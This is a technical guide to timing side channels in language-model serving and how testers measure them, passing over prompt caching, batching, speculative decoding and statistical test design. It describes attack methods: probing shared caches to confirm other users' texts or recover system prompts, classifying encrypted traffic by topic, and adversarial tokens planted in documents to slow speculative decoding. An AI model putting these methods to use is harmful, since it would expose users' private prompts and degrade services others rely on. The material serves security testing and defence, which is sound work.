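# Timing side channels in AI inference: what response times reveal and how to test for it

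## How response time gives information away, and why slow inference matters

A timing side channel lets someone infer hidden data from how long a system takes, rather than from what it outputs. Large language models have several such channels because their response time depends on the text they are processing, what other users have recently sent, and the machine they run on. Someone observing encrypted traffic can't read the messages but can still see when they arrive.

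*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) gives a small example. A user sends the prompt "The quick brown fox jumps", and the server stores the results of processing it. The prompts "The quick brown fox runs" and "A quick brown fox jumps" then arrive. The first shares its opening four words with the stored prompt, so the server can skip most of the work and will tend to answer sooner. The second differs at the first word, so the server has to process all of it. Someone who timed both replies could infer that an earlier prompt had begun "The quick brown fox". Real caches need matches longer than four words, but they work on the same principle.

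The idea comes from cryptography. Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that the time a device takes to perform private-key operations can reveal the entire key, because a simple implementation performs an extra multiplication for each key bit that is 1.

### From prompt to answer

A request to a hosted model crosses the network, passes authentication and any checks the provider runs on prompts, and waits in a queue until the serving software has room for it. The model then processes the whole prompt before producing the first token (a word or a piece of one). This phase, called prefill, is fast per token because the model can process the prompt's tokens in parallel, but its duration still grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens the server has to compute.

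After the first token, the model produces the rest of its answer one or a few tokens at a time, a stage called decode. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model cannot generate them all in parallel, and at every step the hardware must read the model's full weights from memory. Most large services stream the answer, sending each piece as soon as it is ready. If the provider has an output check, it inspects the text during or after generation and may hold pieces back.

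An outsider sees only the intervals between arrivals:

- Time to first token is the delay between sending the request and receiving the first piece of the answer. It covers the network, the input checks, the queue and prefill.
- Inter-token time is the gap between successive pieces of a streamed answer. It reflects decode, plus whatever the network does to the stream. Several tokens may share one packet, which produces a gap of almost nothing and then a long one.
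- Total time runs from the request to the last piece, and includes any output check that delays the end of the answer.

These descriptions follow Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force and not a standard. For an answer of *n* tokens the three quantities fit together as

total time = time to first token + (*n* − 1) × average inter-token time.

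An answer of 201 tokens that starts after half a second and continues at 50 milliseconds (ms) per token therefore takes 0.5 + 200 × 0.05 = 10.5 seconds. If a service does not stream, the whole answer arrives at once and the outsider can measure only the total time, which can still be informative. Gu and colleagues limited the answer to one token, so the total time was the same as the time to first token.

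The documentation for vLLM, an open-source serving program, lists separate records for time in the queue, time in prefill and time in decode. An operator can use these to look up which stage caused a delay, while an outsider has to infer it from the total response time.

### How the answer time comes to depend on content and on other users

If a server did the same work for every prompt of a given length and handled one user at a time, these intervals would reveal little beyond length. Serving software departs from this in several ways, all to increase speed or reduce cost.

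Most language models are transformers, which compute two sets of numbers for each token, called attention keys and values, and use them to process later tokens. The server stores these in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the whole conversation each time it generates a token. An outsider can't learn anything about other users from a cache used only within a single request.

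Prompt caching (also called prefix caching) extends the storage across requests. The server keeps the keys and values after a request ends and reuses them when a new prompt begins with the same text. *CacheProbe* (2026) points out that many requests share an opening, especially in chats, where each new turn repeats the conversation so far. In nearly all chat models, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so reusing them for a shared opening leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Because they depend on all the earlier tokens, the match has to start at the first token. A request whose opening text is already in the cache (a cache hit) skips part of prefill, so it has a shorter time to first token than a request whose opening text the server must compute (a cache miss).

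Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, describe how vLLM does this. It cuts text into blocks of 16 tokens and labels each block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the label of the block before it. For a new prompt, vLLM reuses the longest run of cached blocks that matches the prompt from the start. Providers say they keep cached text for between about five minutes and 24 hours. Whether one customer's text can speed up another customer's request depends on how the provider divides the cache.

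Batching makes each user's response time depend on other users' requests, even when their texts have nothing in common. A graphics processor (GPU) is most efficient when it works on many requests at once, so serving programs process requests together in steps. At each step, the program takes waiting work from the queue, up to a fixed token limit, runs the model once over all of it and releases the results. A user therefore waits longer when more work is ahead in the queue, and a streamed answer changes pace as other requests join or leave the batch.

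Batching also spreads the effect of a cache hit to other requests. On an otherwise idle vLLM server, Sun and Xiao found that a hit on 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 ms earlier, because the whole queue moved up by the full time saved. Someone can therefore detect a hit by timing requests that share no text with the cached prompt, and a provider that delays only the request that hit the cache does not stop the leak.

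Speculative decoding makes the speed of generation depend on the content of the text. As Carlini and Nasr (2024) explain in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model then checks the whole draft in a single run, which is much quicker than writing the same tokens one after another. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, and drafting resumes from there. Four correct guesses are therefore all ready after one run of the large model, while a run in which the first guess is wrong yields far less. As a result, predictable text comes out faster than surprising text. According to Gaikwad, the large model accepts more drafted tokens in code and structured text than in creative writing, which gives an observer a way to tell subjects apart by timing alone.

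### Four causes of slowness

A slow answer can have quite different causes, and they do not have the same effect on a leak.

Weak hardware stretches every computation, and with it the time that a skipped computation saves. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, ran a model with about one billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card. With the processor fixed at 1,500 MHz, the last calculation before each token took about 22.5 ms by itself. (Their attack reads electromagnetic emissions, not timing, but the figure gives an idea of the scale.)

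Large models need more arithmetic per token, so on the same hardware they also increase the time that efficient inference saves. But providers can spread a large model over more processors, so a larger model isn't always slower. The evidence on size is mixed. Carlini and Nasr had more success against the larger models of a family, and suggest that larger models gain more from efficient inference. Gu and colleagues tested Llama models of various sizes at one provider and found no clear relationship between size and how easily they could detect caching. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the timing of tokens during decode and the second concerns the time saved in prefill.

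Many current models write hidden reasoning before they begin the visible answer. Long reasoning adds decode steps, but it does not slow each step or increase the time saved by a cache hit. If the amount of reasoning varies between runs, it may well obscure that saving. At 20 tokens per second, a difference of 100 hidden tokens shifts the start of the visible answer by five seconds. However, the length of the reasoning can itself reveal information, because it affects the total time.

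Finally, requests to a busy server have to wait in a queue. Gaikwad notes that under high load this wait can account for most of the time to first token. The delay gives some information about how active other users are, but it is mostly noise for someone checking whether a particular text is in the cache.

### Why slow computation is easier to time

Timing attacks have usually been hard to carry out remotely. The multiplications Kocher timed on a 120 MHz personal computer each took about 1,168 microseconds (millionths of a second), with a standard deviation of about 12 microseconds. Vanderlinden, Van Goethem and Vanhoef (2026) recount in *Time and Time Again* that researchers long thought such attacks worked only against slow devices such as smartcards, until a 2003 demonstration over a local network. Variation in network delay, or jitter, remains the largest source of noise, and faster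 processors have made the timing differences smaller.

Carlini and Nasr argue that timing differences are easier to measure in language models. A classical attack may have to resolve differences of about a microsecond, for instance to tell whether a processor found a value in its fastest memory. A language model often takes a fraction of a second to generate one token, so the differences are large enough to measure over an ordinary network connection. *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* (Crosby, Riedi and Wallach, 2007) showed that statistical filtering lets an attacker time events across the internet to within 15 to 100 microseconds. A saving of a tenth of a second is at least a thousand times larger than that.

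The size of the saving follows from a division:

time saved = number of tokens skipped ÷ prefill speed in tokens per second.

The table applies it to three prefill speeds, with network jitter of 20 ms. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements.

| Prefill speed | Time saved by skipping 1,000 tokens | Saving as a multiple of the jitter | Cached text that saves 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens per second | 0.1 s | 5 | 200 tokens |
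| 1,000 tokens per second | 1 s | 50 | 20 tokens |
| 100 tokens per second | 10 s | 500 | 2 tokens |

The fastest case is realistic for a data-centre GPU, since Sun and Xiao measured 68 ms for 1,024 tokens, or about 15,000 tokens per second. Even in that case, the saving clearly exceeds the jitter. The last column matters more for privacy because it shows how short a text can be and still produce a detectable saving. At 10,000 tokens per second, a single 16-token block saves 1.6 ms, which 20 ms of jitter would hide from anyone with only one measurement. At 100 tokens per second, the same block saves 160 ms.

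### When noise grows along with the signal

The calculation holds the noise at 20 ms, but a slow system may be noisier. How much an observer can learn depends on the size of the time difference relative to the random variation around it. Suppose the machine in the last row is also running other programs, so that its response times vary by five seconds from one run to the next. The ten-second saving is then only twice the noise, and the leak is harder to see than on the fast server, where the ratio was five. Repeating the measurement helps, but Kocher estimated that the number of samples an attacker needs grows roughly with the square of the noise.

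Load on a real server can make the timing leak much less reliable without eliminating it. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) timed cached and uncached prompts on a vLLM server that was also handling its normal traffic. Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two average times divided by their typical spread, fell from 0.78 with normal traffic alone to 0.21 when two background programs were also sending requests. Increasing the number of programs to four or eight made no further detectable difference. The cached prompt was the faster of its pair 79% of the time without the extra load and 63% with it, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

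That result applies to an observer who simply times each reply. Sun and Xiao replayed recorded production traffic on a vLLM server at up to half its capacity, and a single probe still distinguished cached from uncached texts of 256 tokens or more almost without error. They surrounded the probe with short requests of their own and counted how many server steps those requests took to finish, rather than relying on the raw delay. Queueing delay hardly affects this count. The method needs a short interval in which no other customer's request arrives, and such intervals become rarer as the server gets busier.

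## Decide who could be timing the system and what they could gain

A timing difference matters only if someone who could misuse it can measure it. Exploiting a cache hit that saves 68 ms requires sending a matching prompt, but an eavesdropper on a café's Wi-Fi can learn a good deal from a streamed answer without sending anything. A tester should therefore start by listing the possible observers.

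| Observer | What they see | What they control | Access they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on the network path | Times, sizes and directions of encrypted packets | Nothing | A point on the route, such as a router or the same Wi-Fi network |
| Another customer of the service | Timing of their own requests | Their own prompts and when to send them | An ordinary account |
| Another user behind the same reseller or company account | The same, and often a count of cached tokens | Their own prompts and when to send them | A login with the reseller or company |
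| A program on the same machine | How long its own operations take | Its own work | Permission to run code on that machine |
| An application owner | How long users' answers take, but not their text | Part of each prompt | Users who run the application |

Carlini and Nasr give three examples of an observer on the network path: a malicious internet provider, someone who has compromised a router, and a device on the same wireless network. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes this observer as recording the time, size and direction of each packet. To interpret the recording, the observer needs labelled examples, which anyone with an account can collect by sending prompts and capturing the traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) considers the same method as a way for companies to find unapproved AI agents. The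 drawbacks it lists are that the method needs a point at which to capture traffic and separately trained models for each agent and provider, and that its answer is only probable.

Another customer needs much less to attempt an attack, just an account and a short script. *Mirage* (2026), a proposed defence for shared caches, assumes an attacker who can open several accounts, replay prompts, send them in timed batches and adapt each probe to earlier results. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) assumes this attacker can measure their own time to first token with millisecond precision, but can't access the server's memory or send requests in someone else's name.

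A reseller or company gateway can put people in this position even if the provider keeps its own customers' caches separate. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that gateways often forward everyone's requests with one provider credential, so the provider treats all the users as a single customer with one cache. These users may not need to measure response times, because providers often state in each reply how many prompt tokens came from the cache.

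An attacker who runs a program on the same machine as the model needs more access than the others, but no account with the model. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran such a program on one GPU while a language model ran on another. The program timed reads from its own memory, which slowed down whenever the model was writing to the main memory that both GPUs share. The length of the slow periods had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the length of the model's answers, where 1 is perfect. It also revealed refusals with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955, where 0.5 is guessing, as long as the model's refusals were shorter than its other answers. The attack needs a model that keeps moving data to main memory. It failed on about a third of fresh runs, and the signal was too weak to use on a vLLM server whose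 transfers came in bursts.

If the program runs under the same user account as the model, it may not need timing. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama found in *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) that LM Studio, a desktop app for running models, wrote prompts to a plain-text log in the default setup they tested.

The application owner is the least obvious observer. Carlini and Nasr imagine a research tool that runs on the user's device and calls another company's model. The tool's owner writes the prompt template, but the user's text goes straight to the model provider, so the owner sees only how long the answers take. By changing the template, the owner can ask the model yes-or-no questions about the user's text and infer the answers from the timing. Carlini and Nasr tested this on a number planted in the prompt. They found a question to which the small draft model always answered "no" while the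 large model was nearly always right. When the large model rejected the draft, the second token arrived late, which meant the answer was "yes". In 97% of cases, the owner could tell from the timing whether a guess at the first digit was correct. Most application owners can already read their users' prompts, so this threat matters mainly for products that promise the owner can't read them.

### What timing can reveal

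These observers could be after six kinds of secret:

- The topic or language of a conversation, which affects the pace and packet sizes of a streamed answer.
- Whether someone recently sent a particular text, which a shared cache can reveal.
- A system prompt, meaning the hidden instructions that an application places before the user's message. Because every request to the application starts with it, it tends to stay in the cache.
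- The result of a classification. If a service writes more for one result than for another, the total time gives the result away. A refusal is one such result, and it suggests that the user asked for something forbidden.
- The model's design, since models differ in how fast and how evenly they produce tokens.
- When a user is active. This sounds harmless, but it can expose someone's working hours or a burst of activity before a company announcement.

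### From a leak to misuse

A government that wants to know who is asking a chatbot about a banned subject could send the chatbot many questions on that subject and many ordinary ones, record the encrypted traffic, and train a classifier to tell them apart. It could then apply the classifier to traffic from an internet provider, which knows the subscriber behind each connection. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested the classifier step on 28 models, using packet sizes as well as timing, with the legality of money laundering as the subject. They projected that, with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the subject, an observer could find 5 to 20% of the target conversations for 17 of the models with no false alarms.

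That projection is uncertain because McDonald and Bar Or had only 11,716 unrelated questions. A classifier that made no mistakes on them could still have a true error rate of about 1 in 3,900 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce two or three false alarms for at most one correct flag. These errors wouldn't necessarily make the classifier less harmful, because people who never raised the subject would come under suspicion.

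A company might want to confirm that a rival is giving a certain report to an AI model. It needs a copy of the report, a cache shared with the rival, and the exact text that the rival's application places before the report. For popular tools, that opening text is often public. Sun and colleagues collected 17 public openings from the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and 15 of them contained nothing that changes from one run to the next. The company sends the opening followed by the report. A cache hit means that someone who shares the cache sent the same text recently, but it doesn't identify the sender, so it is strong evidence that the rival used the report only if few others have it. The company also can't repeat the test right away, because its own request puts the report in the cache, and a second request soon afterwards will probably hit whether or not the rival ever used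 the report.

Copying a rival's proprietary prompt is much harder, because the observer has to recover text they have never seen. Starting from a known opening, they try possible continuations, keep the one that produces a longer cache hit, and repeat. According to Sun and colleagues, the feedback must separate one guess from another, and the observer must be able to tell the target's cache entries from those left by their own guesses. The target's entry must also survive many probes, the true continuation must be among the guesses, and the observer must be able to send enough probes. On one live reseller route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight tokens in a row of a text they had planted. The text carried 16 bits of information, equivalent to choosing correctly among four options eight times, which is far short of copying a real system prompt. Caches that match only whole blocks make recovery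 harder still, because with 16-token blocks, guessing 15 tokens correctly saves no time. Checking a suspected leaked copy of the prompt is easier, since a single cache hit is good evidence that the copy is genuine.

### Causing delay instead of observing it

In a latency attack, someone chooses inputs that take a lot of computation to process. Unlike a timing leak, which harms confidentiality, a latency attack harms availability by making the system slower or more expensive for the people who depend on it. In their September 2026 survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues contrast these attacks with ordinary denial of service, which usually floods a server with traffic. A latency attack can be a single request of normal size that triggers far more internal work than usual, so limits on the number and size of requests often fail to stop it. For example, one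 innocuous-looking prompt reportedly led a model to produce tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning.

*Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, October 2026) describes an attack on speculative decoding. The attacker can't change the victim's system but controls something it will read, such as a news article that a summarising service later processes. The attacker adds 20 tokens to the article, chosen so that the large model rejects more of the small model's drafts. The large model then runs more often for each token of the answer, at the service owner's expense.

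The loss compounds, because the large model discards the rest of a draft after the first rejection. If *r*₁ is the chance that it accepts the first token, *r*₂ the chance that it then accepts the second, and so on, the expected number of accepted tokens from a draft of *m* tokens is

*r*₁ + *r*₁*r*₂ + … + *r*₁*r*₂⋯*r*ₘ.

Each run of the large model yields one token of its own in addition to the draft tokens it accepts. With drafts of five tokens and a 0.9 chance of acceptance at every position, a run yields 3.69 + 1 = 4.69 tokens on average. If the attacker lowers the chance to 0.6, the average falls to 1.38 + 1 = 2.38 tokens, about half as many.

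Jones and colleagues searched for the extra tokens with full access to the large model, then tested them on texts they had not used in the search. The experiments covered seven methods of speculative decoding and mainly used Vicuna-13B, an old open model. Averaged over the methods, the main version of the attack reduced the speed-up from speculative decoding by 12.2% on programming tasks, 18.0% on school mathematics and 36.8% on news summaries. In the worst case, the number of tokens per run of the large model fell from 5.68 to 1.77, so the model needed 3.2 times as many runs per token. Speculative decoding had made generation 3.40 times as fast in that case, and the attack cut this to 1.42 times.

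The attack is probably less practical than it looks from these numbers. It usually makes the answer worse, which the service's owner might notice. In the worst case, a score for overlap with a reference summary dropped from 24.2 to 9.7. When Jones and colleagues made the attack preserve the answers to mathematics problems, it lost 66 to 95% of its effect in all but one configuration. The main version also kept only 12 to 43% of its effect when they moved it between two sizes of Vicuna, so an attacker has to know which model the victim runs. That is plausible for a service built on a popular open model, but much less so for a closed one. All the tests handled one request at a time. On a busy server that batches requests, speculative decoding saves less time, so the attack has less speedup to remove, but the wasted work could also slow down other users.

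Some attackers can disrupt other users without making any computation take longer. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied LiteLLM, a gateway through which several teams share the same model servers. After certain failures, LiteLLM stops sending anyone's requests to the affected server for a few seconds, and one customer could trigger this deliberately. Two requests that LiteLLM rejected without passing them to any model were enough to divert another customer to a backup server, though the attacker learns no secret from this.

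Gu, Gao and colleagues point out that an optimisation whose running time depends on the input can expose a system to both leaks and latency attacks. With speculative decoding, someone who watches the stream may be able to infer how many drafted tokens the model accepted, and someone who supplies the text can reduce that number. Jones and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also use leaked acceptance counts to tune the extra tokens against a live service, without a copy of its model. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) reports that inter-token time closely tracks how much of its KV cache a server is using, which could help an attacker judge when the server is near its limit.

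If a system uses speculative decoding, it is worth testing for both the timing leak and the extra work, because a defence may address only one of them. Sending tokens at a fixed pace hides how many draft tokens the model accepted, but the system still does the extra work. A cap on answer length limits that work, but the pace still depends on the text.

### Ranking the threats

Few testers have time to examine every combination of observer and secret. A simple way to set priorities is to score each threat from one to three on each of four criteria and add up the scores.

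| Criterion | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Code on the server, or control of the application | A position on the network | An ordinary account |
| Value of the secret | Minor inconvenience if exposed | Commercial loss | Danger to someone's liberty, health or job |
| People exposed | Dozens | Thousands | Millions |
| Ease of repetition | Often fails | Works, with waiting or retraining | Works at any time |

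The next table applies this to a public chatbot whose customers share a cache and to a server that runs an open model for an office of 30 people. The scores are judgements, and another tester might reasonably change some by a point.

| Threat | Access | Value | People | Repetition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: network observer flags a sensitive topic | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Chatbot: another customer confirms a known text | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
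| Chatbot: program on the same machine infers answer length | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Office: colleague confirms a known text | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Office: someone on the Wi-Fi infers a topic | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Office: program on the server infers answer length | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The network observer gets two points for repetition because classifiers go out of date. After about a month, Carlini and Nasr's classifier for GPT-3.5 suddenly did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. The cache threats also get two because each probe contaminates the cache for a while. If the chatbot's provider gives every customer a separate cache, the second row no longer applies. The totals are only useful for deciding what to test first, since adding points does not measure the probability of harm. For a latency attack, the harm to the victim can replace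 the secret's value.

The office's highest score comes from its small size. For example, a cache hit on a grievance letter points to one of 30 people, and colleagues can often guess which one. The measurement is also easy. Ibrahim and colleagues timed 50 cached and 50 uncached prompts on each of four models, using llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. A simple threshold separated the two groups perfectly, even over an internet connection with a 78 ms round trip. With one nine-billion-parameter model, the first token took 47 ms for cached prompts and 1,150 ms for uncached ones.

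Outsiders may also be able to reach an office server. On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, another program for local models. They also found a flaw in llama.cpp that is more serious than any of the timing leaks. With conversation saving switched on, a client with a valid key could load another client's saved conversation in all 200 trials. An office that finds a direct leak like this should fix it before working on timing.

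## Design a measurement that separates a leak from noise

Once a tester has chosen a threat, the basic experiment compares two conditions that differ only in the secret, and most of the work goes into keeping everything else the same. To check whether a shared cache leaks, for example, the tester sends a text from one of their own accounts, then sends the same text from a second account and times the reply. In the other condition, the second account sends a text that the first account never used. If replies tend to arrive sooner in the first condition and nothing else differs, the cache is the likely cause.

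### Keep everything but the secret the same

A difference in prompt length can be mistaken for a small leak. On a server that processes 1,000 prompt tokens per second, 50 extra tokens add 50 ms. Testers should therefore match prompts by token count, not character count, and use new random text for each trial so that no earlier request can have put it in the cache.

Preparing the cache can affect response times in ways unrelated to caching. If the tester sends a request just before the probe only in the cached condition, an open connection or a busier processor could change that probe's response time even on a server with no cache. The tester can avoid this by sending a preparatory request in both conditions, using unrelated text of the same length in the uncached one.

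The model version, provider, region, service tier and output limit should also stay fixed. Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, sent the same question to several hosted models every hour for five days. Llama-3.1-405B on Together AI took between 6.5 and 450 seconds to respond. For a smaller Llama model, the standard deviation of the response time was 135% of the average when they called it from Wisconsin and 43% when they called it from South Carolina. OpenAI's priority tier reduced the same ratio for GPT-4o from 26% to 16%. These are old models, but a tester who compared cached requests in one region with uncached requests in another could easily mistake such differences for a leak.

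Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, can also affect response times. *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* (Chandrasekar and Kramberger, 2026) reports 21% more tokens per second at temperature 0 than at 0.7, in a test of 1,000 requests on identical hardware.

Even with fixed settings, a service speeds up and slows down over the day. A tester who times all the cached prompts in the morning and all the uncached ones in the afternoon can't separate the effect of the cache from the effect of changing traffic. A better design alternates the conditions and randomizes which goes first in each pair. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), an early study of cache timing, times each target alongside a prompt known to be uncached and uses the difference between the two times. This cancels slow drift, but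 not a burst of traffic that affects only one of the pair.

### Add controls that can expose a faulty test

A negative control is a comparison in which no difference should appear. For a cache test, the tester can time two groups of uncached prompts and analyse them as if one group were cached. If the tester keeps finding a leak, something other than the cache is causing the difference, and the main result can't be trusted. A positive control is a case in which the effect should appear, such as an account repeating its own prompt. Without one, the tester might declare a system safe when the cache was switched off or the test was broken.

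Sun and colleagues built both controls into a sequence of four requests. Account A sends a random text, account B sends the same text, A repeats it, and B sends an unrelated text. Only the second and third requests hit if the accounts share a cache, and only the third hits if each account has its own. When the third request misses, Sun and colleagues record the trial as inconclusive, because they can't test whether the accounts have separate caches if caching isn't working. They do the same if the service retries a request or sends it by a different route. They read the number of cached tokens from each reply, but the sequence also works with timing if the tester repeats it with enough new texts.

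Sun and colleagues also fixed the schedule, the retry rule and the stopping point before each confirmatory run. A tester who checks the result after every ten measurements, and stops as soon as it looks significant, is more likely to report a leak in a system that has none.

### Know what the clock measures

Response times measured at the client include delays from the network and the test program, most of which are absent from times measured at the server. Client timings show whether an outsider could exploit a difference, and server timings help an operator find its cause. Some providers return their own processing time with the reply, so an attacker can read it too. For GPT-4o mini, Gu and colleagues identified cached prompts more reliably with the provider's figure than with their own client timings, but for other models the two worked about equally well.

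The client should use a monotonic clock, which only moves forward, because an ordinary system clock can jump when the computer corrects the time. An operator also shouldn't subtract a server timestamp from a client timestamp, since two machines' clocks rarely agree to the millisecond. *SnowballCost* (2026), a study of very long answers, matches client and server records by request ID instead. An analyst can then see how much of the delay measured by the client came from queueing or decode on the server.

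Several features of a hosted service can distort the client's timings:

- **Streaming.** The first event in a stream may contain no part of the answer. If the server sends such an event before prefill ends, a client that stops its clock there will miss a cache leak entirely. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026), a study of faster decoding methods, ignores events that contain only metadata. It records separate times for the first reasoning text, the first text of the final answer and the end of the request.
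- **Retries.** Many client libraries resend a failed request without telling the user, so one recorded time may include a failure, a pause and a second attempt. The tester should turn this off or log every attempt. Timeouts need care because they remove the slowest replies. If uncached requests time out more often, leaving them out makes the leak look smaller. *Caleta* (2026), a tool for reproducible tests of local models, excludes failed requests from its averages but keeps them in its report.
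- **Routing.** If a provider spreads requests evenly over four servers with separate caches, only about a quarter of the probes reach the server that holds the planted text. The average difference shrinks to roughly a quarter, and the tester needs about 16 times as many measurements to detect it. A gateway may even switch to another model. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) notes that this can produce response times with two or more peaks, but treats timing only as supporting evidence, because load and network conditions also affect it.
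- **Warm-up.** The first request may have to open a connection or wait for the server to load the model. *Caleta* measures this start-up time separately and sends warm-up requests before the real ones. The warm-up text should not share an opening with any test prompt, or it will put that opening in the cache.

The test program can add delay too. Chandrasekar and Kramberger ran several benchmarking programs against a simulated server that answers almost instantly, so nearly all the delay they recorded came from the programs. At 1,000 requests per second, programs that ran as a single process added between 8 ms and 58 seconds. Their own program, which splits the work over several processes, added 0.63 ms. A single process handles incoming tokens one at a time, and it notes the time when it gets to a token, which may be well after the token arrived. The average wait is

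λ*E*[*S*²] ÷ 2(1 − ρ),

where λ is the number of tokens arriving per second, *S* is the time needed to handle one, *E*[*S*²] is the average of its square, and ρ is the fraction of the time that the process is busy. If every token takes 0.1 ms to handle, 5,000 tokens per second produce an average wait of 0.05 ms, but 9,900 per second produce about 5 ms. A simple leak test sends too few requests for this to matter. It becomes a problem when the tester adds background load from the same program that times the probes, so the load should come from a separate machine.

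### Turn the timings into a result

Written as a formula, Cohen's *d* is

*d* = (average uncached time − average cached time) ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation is pooled across the two groups. If uncached replies average 400 ms, cached replies average 320 ms, and both groups have a standard deviation of 100 ms, *d* is 0.8.

AUROC describes how well a single timing separates the groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen cached reply arrives sooner than a randomly chosen uncached one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a *d* of 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.71. Both are worth reporting because real response times usually have a long tail of slow replies. The tail increases the standard deviation, which reduces *d*, but it affects AUROC less because AUROC uses only the ranking of the times.

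Neither number shows whether chance could explain the difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Gu and colleagues used in their audit of prompt caching, compares the two whole distributions. For every possible time *t*, it takes the share of cached replies that arrived by *t* and subtracts the share of uncached replies that did. The largest gap is the test statistic, *D*. If 70% of cached replies and 40% of uncached replies arrive within 350 ms, *D* is at least 0.3. With *n* measurements in each group, the probability of a gap that large in the expected direction, when there is really no difference, is approximately

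*p* ≈ e^(−*nD*²).

With 250 measurements per group, *D* must reach about 0.27 for *p* to fall to 10⁻⁸, the strict threshold Gu and colleagues chose. The test can also detect a difference in spread between groups with equal averages.

Cache hits aren't always faster than misses. At one provider, *CacheProbe* recorded averages of 0.77 seconds for cache hits and 0.46 for misses, although the provider's own token counts confirmed the hits. A one-sided test for faster hits would have missed this difference, so a two-sided test is safer when the tester isn't sure how the system behaves.

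The false-positive rate is the proportion of leak-free cases in which the test reports a leak. Statistical power is the probability that the test detects a leak of a stated size. Both terms can apply to a whole audit or to a single guess, and these two uses are easy to confuse. An audit that combines hundreds of timings may almost never report a leak in a leak-free service, even though an attacker who guesses from a single timing of the same service is often wrong.

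### How background load weakened one leak

Abu Bakar's study of September 2026 shows how much a result can depend on test conditions. Most of its seven experiments used a live vLLM server running an eight-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA GB10, the chip in a small desktop computer. The quiet condition had ordinary traffic and no added load. Each trial timed the response to a text before and after the text was cached, with answers limited to one token and no streaming.

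The drop in average *d* from 0.78 to 0.21 described earlier comes from the main load experiment, in which background programs called workers sent extra requests. Abu Bakar made 12 runs at each load level. The average fell to 0.14 with four workers and 0.08 with eight. These further drops could be due to chance, but the extra workers may still have had an effect.

A separate experiment, with 120 runs at eight levels of load and 750 pairs of timings at each level, measured how much of each probe's duration overlapped with the added requests. AUROC fell from 0.650 with no added requests to 0.531 when they overlapped with about 61% of the probe's duration, then rose to 0.574 when the overlap was almost complete. Abu Bakar suspected that traffic had changed during the two and a half hours of testing, so a further experiment alternated between three levels of load. The leak was again weakest at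 the middle level, but the levels were always tested in the same order within each round, which may have affected the result.

The dip probably occurs because intermittent load can affect one half of a pair and not the other, whereas constant load affects both. The results fit this explanation, since how reliably the cached prompt was the faster of its pair correlated more strongly with fluctuation in the number of simultaneous requests than with the amount of overlap. Abu Bakar couldn't see the server's internal schedule, however, so the cause isn't confirmed. A single run can be very misleading under such conditions. With one worker sending short requests, *d* ranged from −0.91 to 0.79 over four runs, so one tester might have reported a strong leak and another an effect in the opposite direction.

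Abu Bakar then repeated the comparison on other set-ups, with four workers in each loaded condition.

| Set-up | *d* without added load | *d* with four workers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM across two GPUs | 3.42 | 0.51 | Clear drop |
| SGLang on one GPU | 0.07 | 0.19 | Inconclusive |
| SGLang across two GPUs | 0.36 | 0.47 | Inconclusive |

Neither of the small increases in the rows for SGLang, another open-source serving program, is statistically significant, so they don't show that load strengthens the leak there. SGLang also shared its hardware with the busy vLLM server, so it was never tested under quiet conditions. The study therefore supports a conclusion only about vLLM on one type of chip. Abu Bakar also tried to add load to a second vLLM server, which belonged to someone else, but stopped when it became unresponsive. Testers should agree on a limit with the operator before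 adding load to a system that people depend on.

Even without added load, average *d* on the main server varied considerably, from 1.13 in a pilot to 0.78 in the main load experiment and 0.25 in the experiment that alternated between load levels. A tester should therefore measure at several times of day, in both quiet and loaded conditions, and report each result separately. An attacker using the same method could achieve the quiet result by waiting for a good moment, and the loaded result at busy times. Load is not a defence, because it comes and goes, and some methods, such as Sun and Xiao's count of server steps, still work under load.

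### Work out how many measurements the test needs

A common approximation for comparing two averages is

*n* per group ≈ 2(*z* for significance + *z* for power)² ÷ *d*².

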